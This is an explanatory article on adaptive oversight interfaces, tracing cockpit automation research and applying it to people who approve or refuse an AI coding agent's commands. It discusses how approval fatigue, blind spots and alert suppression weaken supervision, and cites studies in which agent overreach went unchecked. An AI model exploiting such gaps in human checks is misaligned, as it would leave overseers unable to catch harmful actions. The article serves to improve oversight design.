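# Adaptive oversight interfaces and the risk of tailoring to each supervisor's blind spots

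## What is an adaptive oversight interface?

An adaptive oversight interface is a tool for supervising an automated system. The tool changes what it shows, flags or handles by itself according to the state, performance or habits of the person using it. Engineers first worked on the idea in the 1970s, for aircraft cockpits. It now matters for AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by running commands and editing files, usually while a person approves or refuses some of the steps.

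Suppose two engineers, Ruth and Dan, supervise copies of the same coding agent. At first, the agent asks each of them for permission before it deletes files or installs a software package from outside the company. Ruth reads the deletion requests closely but approves the packages without checking them. Dan does the opposite because a bad package once ruined a release of his. The tool records every answer, and a month later it shows deletions in red at the top of Ruth's screen and no longer asks her about packages. Dan's screen has changed in roughly the opposite way. The agent's mistakes are no less frequent than before, but it would now install a malicious package without asking Ruth.

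Ruth and Dan are fictional, but the parts of their tool exist. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Hedwig that derives guidelines from a developer's decisions and feedback, then uses those guidelines to adjust when a coding agent asks for input. The paper also describes work by Wu and colleagues that predicts a person's next permission decisions from their earlier ones and the context.

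### The supervisor and what can go wrong

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a long record of approvals means little if the harmful action was one of those approved. The supervisor is the person who watches the automated system and can question, stop or override it.

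*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) repeats four conditions that Sterz and colleagues had set for an effective supervisor. The person needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct (which fatigue can take away) and the motivation to do the job properly. Ruth still has the means to stop a package install, but she doesn't know about it because her interface no longer shows it.

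Several terms from research on automation describe how supervision weakens. Workload is a task's demands relative to a person's capacity, so twenty requests an hour may bore one supervisor and overwhelm another. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening in the supervised system, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A supervisor has it if they know that the agent is halfway through moving a database, that the old copy is the only backup, and that the next step will delete it.

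Complacency is checking an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants. For example, a supervisor might stop opening the agent's changes after one good week, even though one in twenty still contains a fault. The related problem of automation bias is favouring the machine's suggestion over evidence against it, as when a supervisor approves a change after the agent reports that all tests passed, even though the log beside the report shows two failures. Deskilling is losing the ability to do or judge a task after automation takes it over. An engineer who has spent two years approving database changes without writing any may no longer recognise a dangerous one.

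A blind spot is a class of problems that one supervisor notices or acts on less often than the task requires. Ruth's blind spot is packages. Unlike complacency, a blind spot can occur in someone who is careful and well rested.

These conditions reinforce each other. In *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013), Christopher Wickens describes the conventional account, in which workload falls as automation does more, and people check less and remember poorly the actions they did not choose themselves. Both effects reduce situation awareness, so people respond badly when the automation fails. Wickens adds that this is not inevitable, and that good displays and training may prevent it.

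### Static, adaptable and adaptive automation

*Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US Army, sorts automation by what, if anything, changes the division of work between person and system. With static automation, the division stays fixed. A pilot can switch an ordinary autopilot on or off, but it does the same amount whether the pilot is fresh or exhausted. With adaptable automation, the person changes how much the system does, which keeps the person in charge but gives an already busy pilot another task. With adaptive automation, the system changes how much it does during use. It might take on more of the flying when its sensors suggest the pilot is overloaded, and hand some back when the pilot has too little to do.

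All three kinds of interface exist for AI agents. A prompt before every command is static. Rules that users write for themselves are adaptable, and they are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

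Letting the person make the adjustments does not by itself make supervision safer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared three designs with 113 people who supervised a simulated day of agent actions. People's own policies blocked less overreach (actions beyond what the agent should have done) than approval of each action or review by a model, though only the difference from approving each action remained significant after statistical correction. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under those policies, 15 ran automatically and users approved the other 133 when prompted.

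Claude Code's auto mode is a modest example of adaptive automation. An automated classifier reviews each action in place of the user, and the tool returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. These limits are the same for everyone, so the tool adapts to what happens in a session but not to the individual user.

What changes is a separate matter from who changes it. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, distinguish changes in who does a task, when it happens, how the system interacts with the user and what content it presents. For oversight it is convenient to regroup these into three:

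- Who does the task. One version of the traffic collision avoidance system takes over the flying when a crash is imminent, because human reflexes may be too slow.
- What the screen displays. A car's map shows more detail at low speed in a city than at high speed on an empty road.
- Which alerts or approval requests appear. A cockpit system that detects a pilot dealing with an engine fire may hold back every interruption except the essential ones.

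One tool can do several of these at once. Feigh and colleagues describe a communications scheduler for soldiers. When workload was high, it took over sorting messages, changed their order and left soldiers to fetch them when they had time.

Alert suppression, in which the system withholds a warning it predicts is not worth showing, deserves more suspicion than the other changes because the supervisor gets no sign that anything is missing. A supervisor will usually notice a handover of control, and a rearranged display still contains the information.

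### Passing states and lasting habits

An interface can adapt to a user's temporary state, such as tiredness or overload, or to a lasting habit, such as always dismissing one kind of warning. The early literature on cockpit automation did not separate the two. In a 1992 report for the US Navy, *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues called for automation that followed a pilot's workload from moment to moment and, in the same passage, for algorithms fitted to the strengths and weaknesses of individual pilots.

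Mistakes in adapting to a supervisor's habits can last longer than mistakes in adapting to their current state. If a tool wrongly classifies Dan as tired on Tuesday, it gives him the wrong help that day. An adaptation to Ruth's habit has no natural end and applies whether she is rested or worn out. If that habit is a blind spot, the tool withdraws warnings where she most needs them.

A click on "approve" can come from a supervisor's temporary state or from a habit, and the two are hard to tell apart. In an Anthropic experiment, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more prompts. The testers were not working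 on their own projects, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. But the drop over a session looks like declining attention rather than a change in what people wanted. Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the experiment can't show which testers would have missed it on any day.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. A tool that ignores this advice can make a lasting rule from approvals that a supervisor gave only because they were tired.

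A tool that has correctly estimated a supervisor's lasting habit can still respond to it in different ways. Correction is adaptation that raises detection where the supervisor is weak. For example, Ruth's screen might keep prompting her about packages, and show who published each one and what it will be able to reach. Accommodation is adaptation that fits the supervisor's habits without raising detection there, as when the screen stops prompting her. Both could start from identical records of Ruth's behaviour, but only correction leads her to catch more bad packages. Neither her satisfaction nor the number of prompts shows whether she does, and she may well like the accommodating version better.

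Dismissing a warning does not always reveal a weakness in the supervisor. If the warning is nearly always false and the rare true case does little damage, ignoring it is a sensible use of attention, and removing the warning does little harm.

### From cockpits to AI agents

After the Second World War, designers divided work between people and machines once, during design, often from lists of what each did better. In his chapter *Adaptive Allocation of Decision Making Responsibility between Supervisor and Computer*, William Rouse (1976) proposed letting the division change while the system was in use. The same year, in *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems*, Rouse, Chu and colleagues (1976) reported to NASA on a simulator in which a pilot steered along a mapped route while watching a row of dials. When a needle dropped, the pilot had to work through a checklist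 to repair the fault.

The group treated this as a queue of tasks with two imperfect servers, the pilot and the computer, which communicated imperfectly. They planned first to measure how pilots performed without help, then to test an aid that followed the same policy in every situation. They were also studying how an adaptive aid might decide when to step in. Pilots were skeptical at first. Rouse later recalled, in a passage that Parasuraman and colleagues quote, that their comments in 1974–75 ranged from "thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule".

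The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of why supervising a machine is hard in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that designers who distrust human operators still leave them the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. One of those is monitoring, yet even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Another is taking over in an emergency. Skills decay without use, so a formerly expert operator who has only watched for years may have become an inexperienced one, and must step in when the plant is behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual. It is also odd to ask a person to check a computer that the company installed because it makes better decisions than the person does.

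Bainbridge had doubts about adaptive displays too. An interface that is ideal for normal operation may hide an abnormal condition as it develops. A display fitted to someone's overall level of skill could confuse them, because the same person acts by reflex at one moment and reasons from first principles at another. Nobody knew how people would cope with displays that changed outside their control. The first two objections apply almost unchanged to Ruth's screen.

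The military funded further work on the idea through Lockheed's Pilot's Associate, a Navy programme on adaptive function allocation and a Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate for Apache helicopters. But Parasuraman and colleagues admitted that design guidelines still rested mostly on "armchair" analysis. Bennett (1997), in *Dynamically Adaptive Interfaces*, an Air Force study of displays and controls that change in real time, warned that a badly designed adaptive interface could make performance worse. Prinzel (2003), in *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*, a NASA memorandum, described both the hoped-for gains in workload, vigilance and manual skill and published concerns about danger. A decade later Raja Parasuraman, in his part of the history by Hancock and colleagues, cited experiments in which adaptive automation had at least partly relieved uneven workload, complacency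 and reduced awareness. Researchers had still not settled whether the system or the user should make the changes.

AI agents have revived the subject. Faas and colleagues describe experts moving from doing the work to overseeing a machine that does it, a shift Bainbridge would have recognised. But her operator waited for a rare event, while an agent's supervisor may answer hundreds of requests a day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that this person must also pursue their own goal, check the agent's accuracy and foresee the consequences of its steps, all at once. People respond with approval fatigue, meaning they keep approving requests but stop reading them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity name approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. In Claude Code, users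 approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness, but the experiment with the swapped prompts makes it hard to believe that users are checking carefully.

### The case for tailoring

The best reason to fit an interface to the person is that a uniform interface also does harm. Bainbridge warned that "a proliferation of flashing red lights will confuse rather than help", and experience with permission prompts supports this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that user review contributed to the trouble in 105. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 of them, the prompt was uninformative, for instance because it showed a routine-looking command but not what the script behind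 it would do. Tailoring could help with the problem of automatic approval, but uninformative prompts need to be made clearer for everyone.

People can still be attentive when a request seems worth it. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users also disagree with plans over matters of taste, so vigilance doesn't explain the whole gap. An interface that presented fewer, more important questions might therefore get better answers.

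Supervisors also differ from one another. Parasuraman and colleagues argued that a workload that stretches an average pilot to the limit leaves a better pilot with spare capacity, so automation set for the average pilot wastes the better pilot's skill. The same reasoning suggests that a database specialist and a designer should see different explanations of a database change. There is little direct evidence for AI oversight so far. In *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026) found in early tests that personalised highlighting for someone watching delivery drones can beat fixed rules, but they trained it on simulated eye movements.

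A uniform interface doesn't stay uniform for long either, because users tailor it themselves with coarser controls. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission checks turned off.

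## What makes the interface change, and who decides?

A month of recorded answers set off the changes on Ruth's and Dan's screens. Engineers call whatever sets off such a change a trigger. Feigh and colleagues sorted triggers by where the information comes from: the person, the supervised system, its surroundings, the task, or the time and place. Le Blanc and Oxstrand (2014) reviewed the experiments for designers of a new generation of nuclear plants in *Initiators and Triggering Conditions for Adaptive Automation in Advanced Small Modular Reactors*. They sorted triggers by mechanism instead: critical events, measured performance, physiological signals, models, hybrids and the supervisor's own request. Their list is more useful here because the mechanisms differ in how fast they work and how they go wrong.

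### Critical events

The simplest trigger is a rule in which designers specify in advance what will change and under what condition. *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, by de Greef and Arciszewski, describes a ship's combat system that uses distance as the trigger. The crew has to identify every aircraft and vessel on the radar, and if one is still unidentified when it crosses a set range, the software intervenes. Such a rule takes effect immediately, and because the approach of a ship or missile is partly predictable, designers can set the range far enough out to leave time for a response.

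Event triggers are most useful when a person would be too slow. Le Blanc and Oxstrand cite an experiment by Moray, Inagaki and Itoh in which automation that responded to time-critical faults improved the handling of severe accidents. An event can also return work to people. *Adaptive Automation*, O'Hara and Higgins's 2020 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a General Electric reactor whose automatic controls return the plant to manual operation after a major upset such as an emergency shutdown. Claude Code's auto mode similarly returns to manual approval after repeated blocks. Handing work back makes sense only if the person has time to find out what is going on.

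An event trigger doesn't depend on the supervisor's condition, so the interface changes in the same way for someone who is already dealing with the problem and someone who hasn't noticed it. It also doesn't respond to events that the designers failed to list, and an agent that can run any command on a computer can go wrong in more ways than anyone will list.

### Measured performance

A performance trigger measures how well the supervisor is doing, usually through errors or reaction times, and changes the interface when the score passes a set level. It needs a regular flow of behaviour to score, and someone who mostly watches automation may do too little. Laboratory studies often add an artificial second task to get enough behaviour and treat poor results on it as a sign of overload, but de Greef and Arciszewski consider this unworkable outside the laboratory.

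People who supervise coding agents answer many requests, but nobody has recorded the right answer for most of them. A tool can still measure how well a supervisor catches problems by placing known problems, called seeded test cases, in the normal workflow. Suppose Dan answers 200 requests a day, ten of which are seeded. The tool tracks how many of the last ten seeded cases he caught. When that score is low, it starts highlighting the riskiest part of each request and explaining what the command would do.

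It is better to use two thresholds, so that help comes on when Dan's score falls to 60% and goes off only when it climbs back to 90%. The more obvious design gives help whenever the score is below a single threshold, say 75%. Dan usually catches about three-quarters of the seeded cases, so his score would keep crossing that threshold and help would keep switching on and off. The table follows both designs through sixteen cases, using invented numbers. Dan starts with a score of 80% and no help. His score covers his ten most recent results, and each new result replaces the oldest, so the score can stay level after a catch.

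| Seeded case | Dan's response | Score over last ten | Help with one threshold (75%) | Help with two thresholds (60% and 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed | 70% | Turns on | Off |
| 2 | Caught | 80% | Turns off | Off |
| 3 | Missed | 70% | Turns on | Off |
| 4 | Caught | 80% | Turns off | Off |
| 5 | Caught | 80% | Off | Off |
| 6 | Missed | 70% | Turns on | Off |
| 7 | Missed | 60% | On | Turns on |
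| 8–12 | All caught | 60–70% | On | On |
| 13 | Caught | 80% | Turns off | On |
| 14–15 | Both caught | 80% | Off | On |
| 16 | Caught | 90% | Off | Turns off |

The single threshold changes Dan's screen six times, five of them within the first six cases, while his score moves only between 70% and 80%. The pair of thresholds changes it twice. Engineers call the gap between the two levels hysteresis, and a household thermostat uses it to stop the boiler from switching on and off every minute. O'Hara and Higgins describe automation that switches every few seconds as someone's performance drifts around a single set point, and they warn that this could distract people and disrupt their work.

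The trigger is slow even with two thresholds. If Dan has caught the last ten cases and then stops paying attention, he must miss four in a row before help arrives, and by then he may have answered 80 requests. Le Blanc and Oxstrand report a general complaint that performance triggers bring help after the person needed it. The trigger can also fire by chance. A supervisor who reliably catches 80% of seeded cases will still score 60% or lower on about one in eight sets of ten. A longer window would reduce these false alarms but lengthen the delay.

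The experimental evidence for performance triggers is weaker than it first looks. Several studies in Le Blanc and Oxstrand's review found that people did better with a performance trigger than with no automation, but automation that works tends to improve results whenever it comes on. Only a couple found that a performance trigger did better than automation fixed at one level. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) ran a harder test, of whether the timing matters, in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*. They changed the level of automation according to performance for one group and elapsed time for another. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups, although the performance trigger produced more changes. Any change of level might refresh people's attention, whatever triggers it.

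### Physiological signals

A sensor can take readings even from someone who is only watching. The best-known physiological trigger uses an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Software splits the signal into frequency bands and measures the power in each. As people become engaged in a task, the fast beta waves (13–22 hertz) tend to strengthen relative to the slower alpha waves (8–13 hertz) and theta waves (4–8 hertz). The engagement index combines the three:

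engagement index = 20 × beta ÷ (alpha + theta)

The 20 only rescales the result. With invented power values of 6 for beta, 8 for alpha and 4 for theta, the index is 10. If the person's attention drifts and the values become 4, 10 and 6, the index drops to 5.

In *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995) chose this ratio over other indices by testing each one in a feedback loop. Under negative feedback, the system gives a disengaged person manual work and automates the task for a highly engaged one. Under positive feedback it does the reverse, which should push engagement towards one extreme or the other. If an index tracks engagement, the loop should be stable under negative feedback and unstable under positive feedback, and this ratio fitted that pattern best. The test shows only that the index responds to manual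 and automatic work in the expected direction, and someone with a high reading may still overlook a fault.

The original loop reacted to whether the index was rising or falling. This caused misfires, because a bored person whose index rose slightly from a very low level could lose the manual task that was keeping them awake. Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (*Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, 2001) tested a version for NASA that compared the index with each person's own average, recorded beforehand while the person sat quietly. The software recalculated the index every two seconds from the latest 20 seconds of EEG.

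Thirty-six students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a cross while counting high-pitched tones. For twelve of them, their own EEG switched the joystick task between manual and automatic. Twelve "yoked" students each received the sequence of switches that one of the first twelve had produced, so the switches did not depend on their own brain activity. The last twelve received a similar number of switches at random. Everyone completed two 16-minute trials, one with the switches from negative feedback and one with those from positive feedback.

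The students whose own EEG controlled the task had an average tracking error of 8.6, compared with 11.1 for the yoked group and 10.5 for the random group. They also rated their workload at 63.7, while the other two groups rated theirs at about 88. Their advantage came under negative feedback, where they did better than any other combination of group and feedback. The yoked students had the same switches at the same moments, so the amount of switching can't explain the difference. Matching the switches to the person's state seems to have mattered. Still, the task was simple, and each group had twelve students.

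The NASA system also had a single threshold, and under negative feedback it switched about 69 times in a trial, or once every 14 seconds. The researchers had predicted frequent switching and regarded it as a sign that the loop was working. Such switching may do no harm in a joystick task, but a supervisor reading a long code change could not work on a screen that rearranged itself four times a minute.

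Physiological triggers have other weaknesses. Their readings lag because the body responds only after workload has begun to rise. They can also show strain in someone who is performing well, because people put in extra effort when a task gets harder. Readings vary between people, and from day to day in the same person, so the trigger needs separate calibration for each supervisor. Le Blanc and Oxstrand rated the EEG engagement index as one of the two triggers that most consistently improved performance in laboratories, but advised against using it in reactor control rooms for now because the equipment is intrusive and the analysis laborious. They also review an experiment by Lagu, Landry and Yoo in which a trigger based on variation in the time between heartbeats worked better than one based on performance.

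Working adaptive systems remain rare. Vogl and colleagues screened aviation research from 2014 to 2023 and read 133 articles in full. Only 13 used adaptive automation, and most of the rest were reviews, design specifications or conceptual papers.

### Models and hybrids

A model trigger estimates what people will need without measuring them at the time. For example, designers might work out that starting up a reactor is demanding and assign more automation to that phase. Unlike a performance trigger, a model trigger can act before any strain begins. In one experiment that Le Blanc and Oxstrand review, people did better when automation increased with predicted workload than when it was "clumsy" and helped most at the quietest times. But a model of the task describes a typical person on a typical day, so a supervisor who slept badly gets the same help as one who slept well. Other models infer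 people's goals from their actions, and fail when the guess is wrong. Ruth's tool belongs with these, since it predicts her next answer from her earlier ones.

Hybrid triggers combine several sources because each is ambiguous alone. In the naval system, the software keeps its own assessment of every radar contact beside the crew's. A growing number of disagreements between the assessments, and slower responses when the software points them out, suggest that the crew is falling behind. De Greef and Arciszewski found both signs too erratic to use separately, because there were few alerts and reaction times varied widely. So they added a model of how demanding the scene is, based on the number of contacts and how many are unknown, suspect or hostile.

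To check the model, they had eighteen students run scenarios with 9, 19 and 34 contacts and rate their workload every 100 seconds. The ratings rose significantly at each step. They also tested an adaptive version of the system with eight officers and assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy, who performed clearly better with it than without it in busy scenarios. But the triggers in that test relied mainly on performance measures, so it provides less evidence about the full combination.

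How fast a hybrid reacts depends on how designers combine its parts. If any one sign can trigger a change, the hybrid reacts quickly, but a false alarm from any part can also change the interface. Requiring several signs at once makes it steadier and slower. Either way, the supervisor will find changes hard to anticipate, because the same change could follow from a backlog, a slow response or a crowded radar screen.

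### The supervisor's own request

When the supervisor asks for a change, the system doesn't have to infer anything. The supervisor presses a button or picks a setting, and the interface changes at once. The delay comes before the request, because the supervisor first has to notice that they need help. O'Hara and Higgins note that people sometimes leave automation off because managing it would be one more job.

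Who should decide when the interface changes is the central question in a long dispute over authority. Supporters of adaptive automation, in which the system makes the changes, argue that this saves people the work of managing it. Supporters of adaptable automation, in which the user makes the changes, answer that people are rarely surprised by a change they made themselves.

Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* (2006), compared the two approaches in two experiments. Each had 40 students, and the results of 36 were analysed. The students did the joystick task while using pumps to keep two fuel tanks at the right level and watching four gauges for faults that the automation had failed to correct. In one experiment, the EEG engagement index switched the joystick task between manual and automatic. In the other, students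 pressed the space bar to automate it for ten seconds. Each experiment also had a yoked group, whose joystick task switched at times taken from someone else's session.

Students with the brain-based system rated their workload at 58.6, about 20% lower than the 73.5 that students with the space bar reported. No measure of performance differed significantly between the two groups. Most students with the space bar had the joystick task automated only about 7% of the time, though some used automation for as much as 40%. Those who used it more also tracked worse. Bailey and colleagues concluded that deciding when to get help is a task in itself and takes attention from the other tasks. It may also be that students who were tracking badly pressed the bar more often.

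The yoked groups make it less clear that brain sensing was responsible for the result. In the space-bar experiment, the yoked students had no control over the switches, and no sensor matched the switches to their state, yet they rated their workload at 60.5, almost as low as the students with the brain-based system. In the EEG experiment, the brain-based group did not differ significantly from its yoked partners in workload or on any of the three tasks, unlike the students in the 2001 NASA study. The one benefit was that students prone to complacency recalled the instrument readings better when their own EEG controlled the switches. Most of the reduction in workload therefore seems to have come from not having to manage the automation, and a timer might have worked nearly as well.

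The space bar was also a poor example of adaptable automation. Each press gave ten seconds of help, so a student who wanted a minute had to press it six times. Bailey and colleagues accept that ten seconds may have been the wrong length. They also compared students from two separate experiments rather than randomly assigning one pool of students to the two systems.

Other studies support the adaptive side. Le Blanc and Oxstrand describe one by Sauer, Nickel and Wastell in which people who chose their own level of automation did worse than people at any of three fixed levels, except when the automation failed. Those who chose tended to use too little automation. In another study, by Kaber and Riley, the computer either switched the level itself or only suggested a switch, and people did better when it switched the level itself. Weighing each suggestion apparently took effort that the task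 needed. More recently, *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, found that people used automation more accurately when they saw more of how it worked, but that letting them choose how much to see was no better than a fixed setting.

Kidwell and colleagues, however, found that people noticed more changes in a scene and were more confident in their decisions when they controlled the automation than when a performance trigger did, though their workload was higher. Results are better still when people delegate whole jobs, much as a manager might tell a team to search an area, instead of setting a general level of automation. Several experiments found that delegation improved performance, even when people had to go back to fully manual work. Le Blanc and Oxstrand count it as the other trigger with consistent laboratory support. Awkward controls may therefore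 explain much of the poor performance of adaptable automation.

People are bad at noticing when automation has changed mode, which is a real argument against changes they did not ask for. But adaptive systems, like adaptable ones, can be predictable, depending on how they are designed. *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (Gajos, Everitt and colleagues, 2008) varied the predictability of an interface's changes separately from their accuracy, and found that improving either made users much more satisfied. A supervisor may benefit more from an interface that changes by a simple, learnable rule than from one that guesses their needs slightly more accurately.

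The person and the machine can also each have authority to overrule the other. Inagaki and Sheridan, whose work O'Hara and Higgins summarise, distinguish failing to act when action is needed from taking the wrong action. They suggest that people will accept a machine stepping in when they have failed to act, but may resent one that stops them from doing what they want. People are therefore likely to resist a coding tool less when it holds an unanswered request than when it refuses to carry out an approval. *Teaming with Technology* (2025), a meta-analysis, found healthier trust when events or the person's state triggered changes, and when users could see and quickly override them. Changes triggered by performance caused problems when they were opaque or badly timed. Vogl and colleagues likewise recommend that pilots always keep the option of manual control.

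On balance, the evidence favours having the system start the help and letting the supervisor see and cancel it. But most of these experiments involved automation that takes over a task or gives it back. Being able to cancel does little when the system suppresses alerts, because the supervisor sees nothing to cancel.

### Struggling supervisors and missed problems

Most triggers detect that a person is struggling, but not which problems that person misses. Suppose Ruth uses the version of Dan's tool with two thresholds. Eight of her ten seeded cases are dangerous deletions and two are malicious packages. She catches every deletion but neither package. Her score is 80%, so the extra help stays off for as long as this pattern continues.

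The other triggers would do no better. Ruth is rested and busy, so her engagement index is high while she approves the bad package, and a workload model predicts an ordinary afternoon. She doesn't ask for help because she doesn't know she needs any. An event rule would work if the designers had thought to list packages from unknown publishers, but it would interrupt Dan just as often, even though he already checks them.

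De Greef and Arciszewski come closest to the problem when they distinguish global aiding, which takes work away from someone who is overloaded, from local aiding, which deals with one item that a person has missed. They point out that someone who misses an item may not be overloaded. The person may be distracted, or may have looked at the radar contact and judged it unimportant, as Ruth does with packages. But local aiding treats each miss as an exception for a safety net to catch, not as part of a pattern in one person's work.

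The naval software compares its own assessment with the crew's for every contact, so it already has much of the information it would need to find such a pattern. But its trigger adds up the disagreements as a sign of workload and discards what each one was about. Sorting them by type of contact would show what a particular crew keeps getting wrong, provided the software was right in those cases.

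## Does adaptive automation reduce workload without costing awareness?

More automation tends to improve performance in ordinary work but worsen it in the rare cases when the automation fails. O'Hara and Higgins draw on a 2014 meta-analysis in which Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two amounts of automation on the same job. They used a rank correlation, which is +1 if more automation always goes with a higher score and −1 if it always goes with a lower one. The average correlation with performance was 0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 after it broke down and people had to do the job by hand.

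Workload and situation awareness both tended to fall as automation increased, but not consistently, with average correlations of −0.24 and −0.29 respectively. In the eleven experiments that measured awareness, it fell in five, showed no difference in four and rose in two.

According to O'Hara and Higgins, the trade-off arises because people spend the attention that automation frees on other tasks, which improves the overall result, and stop following the automated one. In an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, which O'Hara and Higgins review, students used software that helped them manage faults in a simulated system. At its lowest level, the software guided their search for the fault. At the middle level, it diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair, and at the highest, it also made the repair unless they objected within 45 seconds. On one trial in ten, the software gave no help at all,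 and students coped worse on those trials if they had been using either of the higher levels.

The harm seems to be greatest when automation goes from interpreting information to choosing what to do. In the experiments that included this shift, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, though only two of them seem to have measured it. A tool that highlights the risky part of an agent's command only interprets information, so it is safer than one that approves the command.

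Adaptive automation might reduce workload with less loss of awareness by helping only at busy times. A supervisor who does the work by hand the rest of the time should know more about it when something breaks.

### The pooled estimate

*Teaming with Technology*, Jessica Johnson's 2025 meta-analysis of 35 studies, concludes that adaptive automation lessens the trade-off between workload and awareness. It expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two conditions in standard deviations. Positive values favour adaptive automation.

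| Outcome | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lower workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety, including awareness and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Trust | 0.40 | Wider, but not stated in the text |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.50 means the average person with adaptive automation reports less workload than about 69% of people without it. For a g of 0.30, the figure is about 62%. These would be useful gains, and they suggest that workload can fall without reducing awareness.

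However, the baseline for these gains is unclear, because the comparison conditions include both fixed automation and no automation. Almost any working automation should reduce workload compared with doing everything by hand. The "adaptive" conditions also include adaptable systems, which the user adjusts. The safety category combines awareness scores with responses to critical events and recovery from failures, so a g of 0.30 could come entirely from awareness scores, with no improvement in handling failures.

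The paper is also hard to check. It is a short conference paper that doesn't list its 35 studies. The results section omits the statistics promised in the methods section on how much the results varied between studies. Two of the works it cites on workload are missing from its references. The direction of the effects is believable, since many individual experiments found effects in the same direction, but the exact sizes deserve little weight.

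### Supervising several vehicles

Individual experiments are more informative when they compare adaptive automation with fixed automation as well as with none. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) reports such a comparison with 16 young adults, who each completed twelve five-minute simulated missions. Each participant supervised an uncrewed aircraft and an uncrewed ground vehicle. They had to identify targets that the aircraft detected, decide what the ground vehicle should do when it stopped, answer radio messages and press the space bar whenever an icon moved on a map. Eight icons moved in each mission.

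The help was software that identified the aircraft's targets. In a third of the missions, participants never had it. In another third, it came on halfway through, after four icons had moved. In the adaptive missions, it came on at the same point, but only if the participant had noticed fewer than two of those four movements.

| Measure | No automation | Static automation | Adaptive automation |
|---|---|---|---|
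| Icon movements noticed in the second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the mission answered correctly in the second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating for the mission (0–100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both kinds of help reduced workload and improved awareness. Some of the questions were about where enemy units were, so participants hadn't lost track of the job that the software took over. But Parasuraman and colleagues did not stage a software failure, so the experiment can't show whether participants would have noticed a wrong identification.

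Adaptive help also did better than static help on icon movements and workload, though the difference on the questions was not statistically significant. Participants noticed about 35% more icon movements with adaptive help (the paper prints 54% in one place, apparently by mistake). Parasuraman and colleagues credit the adaptive version with helping people when they needed it, but their own figures don't fit this explanation. Participants noticed so few movements that the help came on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions. Nearly everyone therefore got the same help at the same moment in both versions, so better timing can hardly account for a gain of 15 percentage points. The gain may be due to chance, or to a difference between the conditions that the paper doesn't describe.

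The paper also reports that adaptive help evened out differences between people. In the easier missions, the 13 participants who received help caught up with the three who had done too well to trigger it. But with only three people in one group, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the groups performed equally. People selected for a bad score on four icons would also tend to do somewhat better on the next four without any help.

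### How often it helps and how much it does

If timing did not produce the benefit, the amount of help might have. Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, varied that amount. Students tracked and eliminated moving targets while doing a separate monitoring task. Automation took over part of the target task for 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, at a low, intermediate or high level, and the students worked by hand in between. Kaber and Endsley compared these combinations with fully manual and fully automatic control.

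Workload depended mainly on how much of the time the automation was on. With more automated time, students also did better on the monitoring task because they had more attention for it. Awareness was highest at intermediate levels of automation, and depended mainly on how much the automation did while it was on. But intermediate levels didn't improve performance or reduce workload, and students did best on the target task with low-level automation.

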